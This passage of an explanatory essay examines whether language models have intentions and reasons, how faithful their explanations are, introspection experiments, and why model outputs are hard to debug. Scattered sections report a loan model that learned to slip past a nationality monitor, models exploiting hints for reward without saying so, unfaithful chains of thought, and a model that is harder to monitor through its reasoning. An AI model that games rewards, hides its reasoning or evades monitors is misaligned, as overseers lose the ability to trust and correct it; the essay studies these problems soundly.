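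Ward and colleagues interpret this in two ways. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. If so, the extra sentence changed GPT-4's beliefs as well as guaranteeing the outcome, and the test misidentified its intention. Or GPT-4 may have understood the instructions all along, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Then, they say, it may have intended to instruct the user. A better experiment would name the explosive in both versions and change only what the user claims to know. That would show whether the name alone caused the refusal, but not whether the name changed GPT-4's beliefs or its priorities.

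GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is still no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. It combines behavioural tests with an analysis of the network's internal representations, using an agent that moves through a grid towards a target. The agent's performance depended on the grid's difficulty and held up when the grid changed without becoming harder, as we would expect if it were pursuing the target and not repeating memorised routes. But the researchers had set the target themselves, whereas in a conversation we usually have to find out what the goal is.

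### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour wouldn't reveal its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this while studying how a machine could learn what people want. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its mistakes. A pair explains the agent's policy π if

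p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because we can always choose one that ignores the reward and produces π. The table shows four explanations of a model that always warns people about bleach and ammonia.

| Goal | How the model pursues it |
|---|---|
| Keep people safe | It chooses the best action for its goal |
| Endanger people | It chooses the worst action for its goal |
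| None | It gives warnings whatever its goal is |
| Produce exactly these warnings | It chooses whatever scores highest at that moment |

Watching the model in more situations can't separate these explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the investigator knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not tell us which goal, if any, a model is pursuing. Suppose we measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into the explanation with no goal, so that explanation is about as simple as any can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes very little code, so "keep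 people safe" and "endanger people" are about equally simple explanations of the same behaviour.

They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify exactly when and how the person makes mistakes. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one that gives any chosen explanation a very short name.

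People still judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Ward and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat GPT-4 as an agent that reliably makes good choices. Without it, the heart-attack test can't rule out that the model wanted to harm the user but was extremely bad at doing so. The assumption seems reasonable there, because training that rewards helpful answers is unlikely to produce such a model. But this justification relies on evidence about GPT-4's training, which the test of its behaviour didn't provide.

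Another difficulty is that a model's beliefs and goals may change between the two prompts an investigator compares. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* because the kind of deception that worries them requires a model to try to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They think it is difficult at best to establish what a model's beliefs and goals are, and that the question may sometimes have no definite answer.

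In one experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Alibaba's Qwen. Gemini then kept saying it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They suspect that the first instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its statement a mistake rather than a lie. They contrast this with a set of invented scenarios, including one where a secret agent hides a security breach from the president. Gemini answered that prompt with stage directions, like an author writing a scene. In these scenarios, it almost always gave its real identity when a user told it to stop role-playing.

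A model's goals can be just as unclear. In another test, a user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help him build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then said it had done so to disrupt his plan. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably combining its tendency to refuse with the instruction to give one letter, since a model that wanted to deceive him wouldn't have told him. But they concede that it may have wanted to deceive him and been unable to hide it, which would produce the same reply.

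Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or just acquired a habit of writing that way. They would guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say further tests are needed to find out. They compare the model to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, it has probably learned a trick and isn't trying to change the owner's mind.

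### Looking for intentions inside the network

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns behaviour, so evidence from inside the network might rule out some explanations. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes five typical features of human intentions. They direct behaviour instead of describing the world, can concern the distant future, can leave details open, commit a person to one option, and guide further planning. He looks for these features in the internal states of language models.

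One candidate comes from research on how models pick up a task from examples. If a prompt lists "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then gives "up", a model will usually answer "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found a pattern of numbers inside the network that helps the model produce the opposite of a word. They call this pattern a function vector. When they added it while a model was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare".

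The other candidate comes from Anthropic's study of how Claude writes rhymes. Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An internal feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced the words in the middle of the line as well as the rhyme at the end.

Williams finds both candidates fairly similar to intentions in how far ahead they look and how much detail they leave open, and the rhyming case also shows good evidence of planning. The similarity is weakest on commitment, because features for other possible rhymes, such as "habit", were active at the same time as "rabbit", and they all influenced what Claude wrote. A person who intends to spend a week in Denmark doesn't also intend to spend the same week in Thailand. Some of the commitment might come from the text instead of the network,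 because once Claude has written "His hunger was like a starving", it has to continue from those words, and few rhymes still make sense.

It is also uncertain whether these states have the function of directing behaviour. On a historical view of function, such as Millikan's, that depends on why training favoured them. Pretraining compares a model's predictions with existing text, so it may have favoured the "rabbit" feature only because the feature helped to predict what a human poet would write. Training on the model's own answers could have given the feature the function of guiding what the model writes.

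*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a stricter procedure, in which a state counts as a belief, desire or intention only if it performs the functions typical of exactly one of them. If commitment is one of the functions required for an intention, neither of Williams's candidates would qualify. Williams doubts that the question has a clear yes-or-no answer and thinks it may be more informative to say which features of intentions a model has. This seems right for most practical purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to change a rhyme needs to know that "rabbit" is active early, whether or not that state counts as an intention.

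### Whether explanations can give a model's reasons

Engineers also talk about a model's reasons more loosely. Explainable AI is a field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable, often by showing which parts of the input affected them most. If one of its tools highlights "ammonia" in the parent's request, an engineer might say that the model's reason for giving a warning was that she mentioned ammonia.

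Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that this is a mistake on both main views of reason explanations. On causal views like Davidson's, an agent's motivating reason must seem to the agent to favour the action, and it is unclear how the states of an opaque network could amount to that attitude. On interpretative views, the explanation must show why the decision looked good to the decision-maker. Whoever gives the explanation should be able to say why the reason mattered, and the decision-maker needs recognisable beliefs and concerns. A highlighted word provides none of this. Graff recommends describing the results as causal explanations, partly because talk of reasons may encourage people to rely on a system too much.

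Graff is replying to John Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues, who have argued that explainable AI provides reason explanations. Logins (2025), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, also wants the field to move from causal explanations towards reasons. One argument for this is that people don't know everything that causes their own decisions, and we usually accept a simplified account of their reasons. It may therefore be unfair to expect more from a machine.

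*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* replies that people and AI systems aren't equally opaque, because giving a reason often affects what a person does next. A parent who tells the babysitter that she keeps the bottles apart for her child's safety has some motive to keep doing so. Her explanation helps make itself true, whereas a tool that highlights "ammonia" has no such effect on the model.

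Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate the model's reasons for its output from reasons to accept that output. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that explainable AI can provide justificatory reasons, which are considerations that support an output. The fact that the mixture gives off a toxic vapour justifies the warning, whether or not that fact influenced the model. Someone deciding whether to trust the warning may need only this kind of reason, but someone tracing the warning to its source needs to know what produced it.

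Graff's argument is strongest for systems that only sort things into categories, such as one that approves or rejects loans. A chat assistant can answer questions about why something mattered, and its answers mention recognisable concerns. But the interpretative view requires those answers to be accurate, and they may not be, even if they are fluent.

### Sampling, choice and agency

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models act for reasons at all. His main concern is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent that makes commitments and regards its actions as its own. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to it. Keshet thinks a model's outputs, like a thermometer's reading of 22°C, are about something only because people interpret them that way. He adds that drawing "ammonia" instead of "vinegar" from a probability distribution isn't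 a choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of the result.

Keshet is right about randomness, but this proves less than his title suggests. If the software always takes the most probable token, no randomness is involved, and we can still ask whether the network responded to reasons when it computed the probabilities. His claim that the network's operation consists entirely of learned statistical mappings doesn't answer that question either, since a complete description of a brain's chemistry wouldn't show that the person had no reasons. He also says that training doesn't involve sampling, which is true of pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model generates its own answers by sampling and is rewarded for the better ones.

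Keshet replies to Dennett that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it, but doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system. Dennett would deny that there is any further fact about whether they are meaningful to it. Ward and colleagues' test can't settle this dispute, because even if a model passed it perfectly, Keshet could still say that nothing mattered to the model.

Responsibility also requires more than acting for a reason. A cat may push a glass off a table for a reason, but nobody expects it to justify itself. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, use cats to argue against taking human agency as the standard. On their account, an agent's actions and goals always depend on its environment, its abilities and what it has learned and achieved as an individual, and its actions change these in turn. They conclude that the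 language models of the time weren't agents, but that a system with the right kind of memory and tools might become one. An assistant that keeps notes on what it has tried comes closer to meeting their condition than one that starts every conversation afresh and so has almost no history of its own.

### When reasons are the wrong explanation

In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) ask why impressive models sometimes behave irrationally, and compare this with a problem in the social sciences. A researcher who sees strange behaviour in an unfamiliar culture has to decide whether it makes sense in a way she hasn't understood or really is irrational. They favour a pragmatic approach that allows for several kinds of explanation, and think some behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms.

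Either kind of explanation could suit the shop's assistant. Suppose it mentions pool chlorine to customers who might have a pool and leaves it out for those who live in a flat, however they phrase their questions. We can then predict its behaviour well by assuming that it is trying to keep them safe. But if it mentions pool chlorine whenever a customer types "bleach", even after she has said that she has no pool and never will, looking for training texts that mention the two chemicals together would be more useful.

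## How far a model's own explanations can be trusted

Asking the shop's assistant why it mentioned pool chlorine is much easier than searching its training data. It might reply that many people who buy bleach also own pool chemicals and shouldn't mix the two. That explanation is plausible because it gives a sensible reason for the line, but it is faithful only if that reason led the assistant to write it. The true explanation might sound much less sensible, for example that the two chemicals often appeared together in the training text.

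The assistant gave this explanation after writing the line, so the explanation can't have influenced the line. Many models now also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. The network processes that passage when it computes the answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but it may not. The network may already be likely to give a particular answer before it writes the reasoning, and then produce reasoning that leads to that answer.

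### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what caused an answer, so they test explanations by adding a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. The score is

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

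Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first option was the correct answer to every example in the prompt. The models picked up this pattern and began to favour the first option. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen tested two models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In a related experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

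Young then ran a larger test on 12 open models from nine families, using 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. One hint said a Stanford professor believed the answer was a particular option. Another said the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the answers it had changed. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size only weakly predicted the rate.

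DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, he counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement, and the model may have been updated between the tests, so the higher score doesn't mean it had become more faithful.

The criterion used to score a chain of thought matters a great deal. Young used two methods. For the main results, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method searched for phrases such as "the professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgement of the hint, and sent only unclear cases to three AI judges.

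| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags give the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

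The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half of those cases the main judge did not classify the reasoning as relying on his opinion. A model can mention an influence and still present its answer as the result of something else. The ranking of models also depends on the method, with Qwen3.5-27B first by phrase search and seventh by the main judge.

Some answers probably changed by chance, as they might after any added sentence. Young's sixth hint gives a rough idea of how often. It only moved the wrong option to first place, and just 186 answers changed to match. If 186 of the 650 answers in the table's first row also changed by chance, and none of their explanations mentioned the hint, then about 50% of the remaining explanations mentioned it, instead of 35.5%.

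These rates determine how much an engineer can infer when an explanation doesn't mention a hint. Suppose the engineer initially puts the chance that the hint influenced the answer at 50%, and the model never mentions hints that had no influence. If the model acknowledges 70% of the hints that influence its answers, the omission lowers that probability to 23%. If it acknowledges 35.5% of them, the probability falls only to 39%.

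Perhaps neither rate applies to the pool-chlorine line. The prompt doesn't state an association learned in training, so an explanation can't repeat it from there. In this respect, such an association is more like Turpin's pattern of answer positions than the professor's opinion.

The final answer is even less informative than the chain of thought. A rougher keyword count found hints acknowledged in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt was to select exactly one option, so the final answers may have been too short to include an explanation.

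### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example of an unfaithful explanation. The researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59, and found that it used several paths in parallel. One estimated the total and another worked out its last digit. If the estimate is in the low to middle nineties and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as people learn to do after adding the 6 and the 9.

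Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing addition in a single pass through the network. If so, nothing in its training required the explanation to match the calculation. Carrying the 1 shows that 95 is correct, but Claude didn't find the answer that way.

A chain of thought can go wrong in the same way. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal features represented the step it wrote down, finding the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, so finding no calculation is weaker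 evidence of an inaccurate explanation than observing the backward reasoning.

### Whether a model can look inward

A model's explanation of its earlier output can be better than an outsider's guess only if the model has some access to what happened inside it. The network's design allows this, because attention can still draw on the hidden states computed for the earlier text while the model writes its explanation.

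Philosophers call a person's special way of knowing her own mind privileged access. For example, she knows that she is hungry without watching what she does. An accurate self-report isn't enough to show that a model has such access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, but a different model could infer the temperature just as well from the sentence.

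The evidence from models' predictions about themselves is mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same record of that behaviour. The first model predicted better, which suggests that it had information the record didn't contain. But training may have created this ability. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models could predict their own behaviour without such training, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pushback or lying under pressure. The correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation of 0.28. The models seem to have been describing a typical AI assistant.

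A more direct test is to put a known state into the network and see whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments of this kind that Anthropic first published in 2025. To represent "all capitals", for instance, he recorded the hidden states for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. He then added the difference, v, to the hidden state h while the model answered a question:

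h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether the model noticed one. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported this at the start of its reply, before it had written anything it could have used to infer the injection. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength.

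Lindsey counts a model's report on its own state as introspective only if the report is accurate and depends on that state through the network's internals, rather than through text the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in that state, because otherwise injecting the concept "love" might simply make it say "love". He concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition, and warns that other details in the replies, such as a description of the thought as overly intense, may be invented.

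Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it wrote something. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense, and asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states before that word, the model said it had meant to write the word. Its explanation therefore drew on its earlier states, as a faithful explanation should, but the injection also led it to claim an intention it had never had.

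In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, the Qwen model reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and the Llama model in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the control trials, which had no injection. The models named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

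Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. In a further experiment, they stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. The correct names had apparently come largely from the injection pushing the model towards certain words.

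Injections also made Qwen more willing to say yes to other questions. At one setting, it said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injected thoughts more often than it said yes to either question, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is real. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

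Critics also question whether detection counts as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions whether they represent their own states or only react to an irregularity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change is introspective if the report depends on the change through internal processing and isn't just a direct translation of it. Either way, a model that can report only that something is odd won't much help an engineer who wants to know why a line appeared, because the engineer needs to know the content of the internal state.

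Smaller models may not manage even that. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected states representing pain, sadness and fear into models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and compared their reports with reports based on the text alone. Across 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, the injected state helped a model name the right emotion in only two trials, each in a different combination.

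Training can improve these reports. One 32-billion-parameter model learned to detect 95.5% of injections without false alarms. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that such training may install a mechanism for that one task, so the result doesn't show what ordinary models can do.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) proposes an account of which states a model can report. Its method estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect the probability of each word, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the method picked out "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

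These states make up a small part of what the network represents. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the associated states largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that the states a model can report also affect what it does.

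The researchers could read these states from outside, so the model has privileged access to them only compared with someone who sees just the text. The model may also report a state inaccurately when asked, even if it can put that state into words. But the account might explain the addition example. If Claude's parallel paths lie outside the reportable part of the network, it couldn't have described them and would have had to rely on what it had learned about how people add.

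*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests checking directly whether a model's decision and its report of that decision share an internal computation. Claude's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1 would probably fail that test, even though its arithmetic is correct.

### People make up reasons too

Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to "Telling more than we can know", a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its studies, shoppers examined four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had affected them. The position of the answers likewise influenced Turpin's models, and their explanations left it out.

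Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general beliefs about what causes such behaviour, which an onlooker could apply just as well. These explanations are often right, because the obvious cause is often the real one. An accurate explanation is therefore not evidence that the person or model giving it has privileged access to the causes of the behaviour.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people will even explain choices they didn't make. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended the choice, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Claude's claim to have meant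 "bread" is similar, although Lindsey had to change its internal states as well as its text to get that response.

People misreport their reasons and still act for reasons, so a model that misreports its reasons may still have had some. But this comparison with people doesn't make a model's explanations better evidence. Suppose that nine in ten of the assistant's pool warnings appear because the customer mentioned a pool, and the rest because of a quirk of training. An assistant that always cites the customer's mention of a pool is right 90% of the time, but it is wrong about every warning caused by the quirk, and those are the ones the engineer needs to find.

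We also don't rely on people's explanations alone when a lot is at stake. The Delaware court rejected Krafton's stated reasons for the dismissals after comparing them with the company's messages and conduct. Models are easier to check than people, because an engineer can run the same prompt a thousand times with and without the suspected cause. Human confabulation is a good reason to be careful with anyone's account of their motives, but it doesn't justify accepting less evidence from a system we can test more thoroughly.

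### When a task needs written reasoning

A chain of thought is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model can't do the task without it. A network usually has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can do before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. For example, a customer might ask how much floor cleaner she needs for 14 rooms of different sizes. If the assistant needs the areas it wrote down to work out the total, changing one of them should change its answer.

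Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran tests like this on Claude models in 2023, cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. Young reports that the answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. Hint tests are a hard case for chains of thought, because a model can copy the professor's answer without writing any reasoning.

Young discusses an argument by Bowen Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can also help people monitor a model even if it isn't fully faithful. For example, someone trying to catch an AI agent planning to steal a password needs the plan to appear in the text, but doesn't need a complete list of what influenced the agent. OpenAI developed 13 evaluations of how well such monitoring works. According to a summary by the marketing firm Winsome Marketing, monitoring chains of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring actions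 alone.

This advantage may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. They make an innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, but they don't show that Astra behaves worse. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

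New network designs could also reduce the need for written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which allow more steps between tokens by passing hidden states through the same layers more than once. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

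OpenAI says that keeping chains of thought monitorable is still a core goal, but that the Astra results show the importance of methods that don't depend on them. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, train a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from the network's internal computation as it writes each token. The classifier presumably needs examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and Young's two scoring methods often disagreed about whether reasoning was faithful.

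## Why root causes are harder to find than in conventional software

An engineer who can't rely on the shop assistant's own account of the pool-chlorine line has to look for its root cause directly, as programmers do when an ordinary program goes wrong. The root cause is the earliest factor whose correction would have prevented the outcome. Programmers have good methods for finding it, but these depend on features of programs that language models mostly lack.

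### How a programmer traces a fault

*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) divides debugging into reproducing a failure, finding its root cause and correcting the error. It defines a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. Only an experiment can prove a cause in this sense, because the programmer has to remove the suspected cause and see the failure disappear.

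One of their examples is a short program that multiplies together all the whole numbers between two limits. Suppose a programmer adapts it to calculate factorials but mistakenly makes it start at 0 instead of 1. She asks for 5 factorial and gets 0, which she knows is wrong because 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 is 120. She runs the program again and gets 0 again, so she can reproduce the failure. She then tries smaller inputs and finds that even 1 factorial comes out as 0, so the size of the input doesn't matter. Next she prints the running product after each step and sees that it begins at 1, drops to 0 at the first multiplication and stays there. She changes the starting number to 1, runs the program and gets 120.

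For larger inputs, software can do the shrinking. A method called delta debugging splits the input in half and tests each half. If one half still triggers the failure, the method continues with that half. If neither does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces and tests each piece alone, then tests the whole input with each piece removed in turn. It stops when removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, applied this to a crash in the Mozilla web browser. In 139 automated tests, it reduced 95 user actions to three and an 896-line web page to one line.

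### Replaying an answer

Unlike the factorial program, a model that samples its tokens does not give the same result every time. Commercial services still give different answers to the same prompt when the temperature is set to zero, which should prevent this by making the software always take the most probable token.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

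A model can answer the same prompt differently depending on how many other people are using the service, though not on what they write. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and it may divide up the additions differently when the batch size changes. The resulting differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this isn't the main reason, because the operations that produce a model's text normally give identical results when a server repeats exactly the same work.

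To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

The company then rewrote the operations that add up many numbers so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out the same, but the fix makes a model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

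Exact replay doesn't explain an output by itself. An engineer who gets the pool-chlorine line in every replay has ruled out server load as the cause but still doesn't know what the cause is. Replay gives experiments a fixed starting point, but the engineer should still compare many sampled answers to each version of a prompt, for the same reasons as in the tests of GPT-4's intentions.

This means each test in delta debugging can take hundreds of answers. Suppose the line appears in 1% of answers. If an engineer deletes part of the prompt and the rate stays at 1%, they need 299 answers to bring the chance of never seeing the line below 5%. A search with 139 tests, like the one for the Mozilla crash, could need more than 41,000 answers. Shrinking a prompt can also turn it into a different request. For example, cutting "I don't have" from "I don't have a pool" gives the assistant a good reason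 to mention pool chlorine.

### Deciding what counts as a fault

The programmer knew the answer should be 120, but there is no single correct warning about bleach. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in systems built on language models as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that different answers to the same request can be equally acceptable, and that what is acceptable may depend on who is asking. When a test fails on one run and passes on the next, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, an unlucky sample or a problem in the environment.

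A bad answer may also break no stated rule. The shop's system prompt required a safety note with every product, and a warning about pool chlorine meets that requirement. The warning may be accurate and still be irrelevant to a customer who lives in a flat.

Without a specification, the root cause depends on what the engineer would have preferred. If the assistant should mention pools only when a customer does, the earliest factor to correct may be an association in the training text. If it should ask customers whether they have a pool, the root cause may be a missing instruction in the system prompt. Two engineers who agree on all the evidence could therefore name different root causes.

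Some faults appear only across many answers. Suppose the assistant recommends the shop's own brand in 60% of its answers when the shop wanted 50%. Each recommendation is acceptable on its own, so the engineer has no failing case to replay or shrink.

### Finding where the fault is

In the factorial program, the running product has a name and a value that the programmer can read, but the thousands of numbers in a hidden state have no names. Researchers can interpret some of them, as Anthropic did with the "rabbit" feature, and attribution methods can estimate which parts of the prompt or network contributed most to an output. Neither approach gives the engineer a complete, readable record of the calculation.

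The programmer also found the whole fault in one character. A single weight in a network rarely matters that much, because each token's score is the sum of many products. Suppose the score for "pool" is 4, the sum of 4,000 products of 0.001 each. Setting the weight in any one product to zero lowers the score to 3.999, which reduces the token's odds by about 0.1%. If the engineer removes the weights one at a time, none will seem to be a cause, although together they produce the line. In real networks, some parts matter much more than others, but the engineer usually can't expect to find one faulty number.

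A repair can also change unrelated behaviour, because the network uses the same weights for many different requests. The simplest case is a change to the last step of the calculation, where a token's score is w · h. Here w is the token's list of weights and h is the final hidden state. To make "pool" less probable after a question about bleach, the engineer can subtract a multiple of that question's hidden state from the weights:

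w′ = w − ηh

In some other context, with hidden state h′, the score then changes by

w′ · h′ − w · h′ = −η(h · h′)

The score in the other context stays the same only if h · h′ is zero. Suppose that h · h is 1, h · h′ is 0.6 and η is 2. The score for "pool" after the question about bleach falls by 2, which cuts its odds relative to any other token to 14% of what they were. If h′ comes from a customer asking how to look after a swimming pool, the score for "pool" falls by 1.2 there, and its odds drop to 30% of what they were.

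The engineer could look for a change that doesn't affect this customer's answer. But a hidden state has only a few thousand numbers and there are far more possible contexts, so a change that affects the bleach question will almost certainly affect some other context too. The effects of changing earlier layers are even harder to predict, because every later layer processes the result. The engineer therefore has to confirm a repair by testing behaviour that seems unrelated to the fault, but it's impossible to test all of it.

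Adding "Don't mention pools unless the customer does" to the system prompt is much easier to check and undo. It may well remove the line from the output, but it leaves the association in the weights, where it could affect another application that uses the same model.

### When two sentences are each enough

Even with unlimited replays, asking what would have happened without some part of the prompt can give the wrong answer. Suppose the shop's system prompt includes "Warn customers about dangerous mixtures" and a parent's message includes "Tell me what I shouldn't mix this with." An engineer tests all four combinations and gets these invented results.

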